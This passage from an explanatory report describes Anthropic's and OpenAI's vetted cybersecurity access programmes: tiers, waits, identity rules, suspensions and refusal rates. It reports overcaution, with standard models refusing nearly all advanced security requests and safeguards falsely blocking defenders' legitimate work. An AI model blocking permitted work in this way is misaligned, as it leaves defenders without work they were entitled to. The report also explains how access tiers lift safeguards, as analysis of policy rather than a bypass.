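In October, Anthropic aimed to answer all applicants within seven business days. It now aims to answer applicants doing defensive work within two days, but offensive testers wait longer than before. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while they wait. Customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days for Mythos, the most capable model in the programme.

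Approval alone often doesn't remove the blocks. On most of Anthropic's products, an administrator must also assign the access to the right people. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and in its coding tool, Codex, a user has to switch it on before making a request. A team that skips this step will keep getting blocked and may conclude that the programme doesn't work. An employer should therefore apply well before an incident and test the access on real work.

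#### Identity and data conditions

The identity checks and security conditions are needed because an attacker who steals an account in such a programme gets a model with fewer limits. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require even Defense Access members to use a phishing-resistant login method, and will stop accepting long-lived API keys, the codes that programs use to log in. OpenAI warns that individual Daybreak members who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose their account permanently. These measures make accounts safer, but they also use up some of employees' compliance budget.

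The 30-day retention rule also applies to Mythos models by default, except for organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. OpenAI handles data retention separately, so approval for Daybreak does not include an exemption.

Members can also lose access at a bad moment. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of an error in its verification process and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee readmission. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that suspicious activity can lead to a seven-day suspension from its cybersecurity models. If a company hasn't given each user a separate identifier, the suspension can cover the whole organisation. An analyst who examines malware during a break-in could then get every colleague working on the incident suspended. The company can ask support to restore access before the seven days end.

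#### The refusals that remain

According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue members get the standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and must use an older model such as GPT-6 Sol to get fewer refusals. This resembles a fallback, except that the member chooses the older model in advance. Red members get fewer refusals on the newest models as well.

OpenAI measured how much difference the tiers make by counting how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login.

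| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the safeguards around the model, as Blue does, raised the response rate by only half a percentage point. Nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training, so only a model with different training could remove them. A penetration tester who obtained Blue would have gained almost nothing. But OpenAI reserves this kind of work for Red, so the test does not show how much Blue helps with incident response or malware analysis, where most defenders would use it. The test also measures only whether a model responds, not whether the response is any good.

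Models that refuse less don't always do better work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more permissive model, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to shorter, less detailed reports. A team with both models would benefit from comparing them on its own tasks before moving all its work to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

#### Evidence of results

There is still little evidence that these programmes improve security. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete research tasks on which earlier models had spent weeks, on and off, without success. This is a testimonial from a partner that OpenAI chose. It also compares a new model with older ones, so the gain could come from greater skill as much as from fewer refusals.

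OpenAI also used the model to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, and over 400 in the core of a popular operating system. Google has fixed the more serious Chrome flaw. These valuable discoveries show what a permissive model can do for defence when its developer uses it, but not what outside members have achieved with it.

The programmes' public documents do not include the share of applicants approved, the actual waiting times, the number of false blocks before and after approval, or the number of members who misused their access. An employer can still measure its own benefit by comparing false blocks, completed tasks and visits to outside AI services in the months before and after it joins. Vendors could measure the benefit much more reliably by admitting equally qualified applicants in random order while there is a queue, and comparing those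 admitted with those still waiting.

#### Results without direct access

Some defenders may not need access to the unrestricted model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output, such as a security alert or a suggested repair. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to use Mythos to scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They get a list of flaws with ratings and suggested fixes, but cannot instruct the model to write an exploit. Security companies are building the model into their own products in the same way.

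A company that mainly wants to find and repair flaws in its own code can use this approach to avoid the identity checks and most of the waiting. But its developers still make the repairs with their usual models, so a safeguard could block a repair after the scan has found the flaw. The approach also suits only tasks that a product designer has foreseen. An incident responder with a log full of unfamiliar commands has to ask new questions as the evidence comes in, and still needs a model that will answer them.
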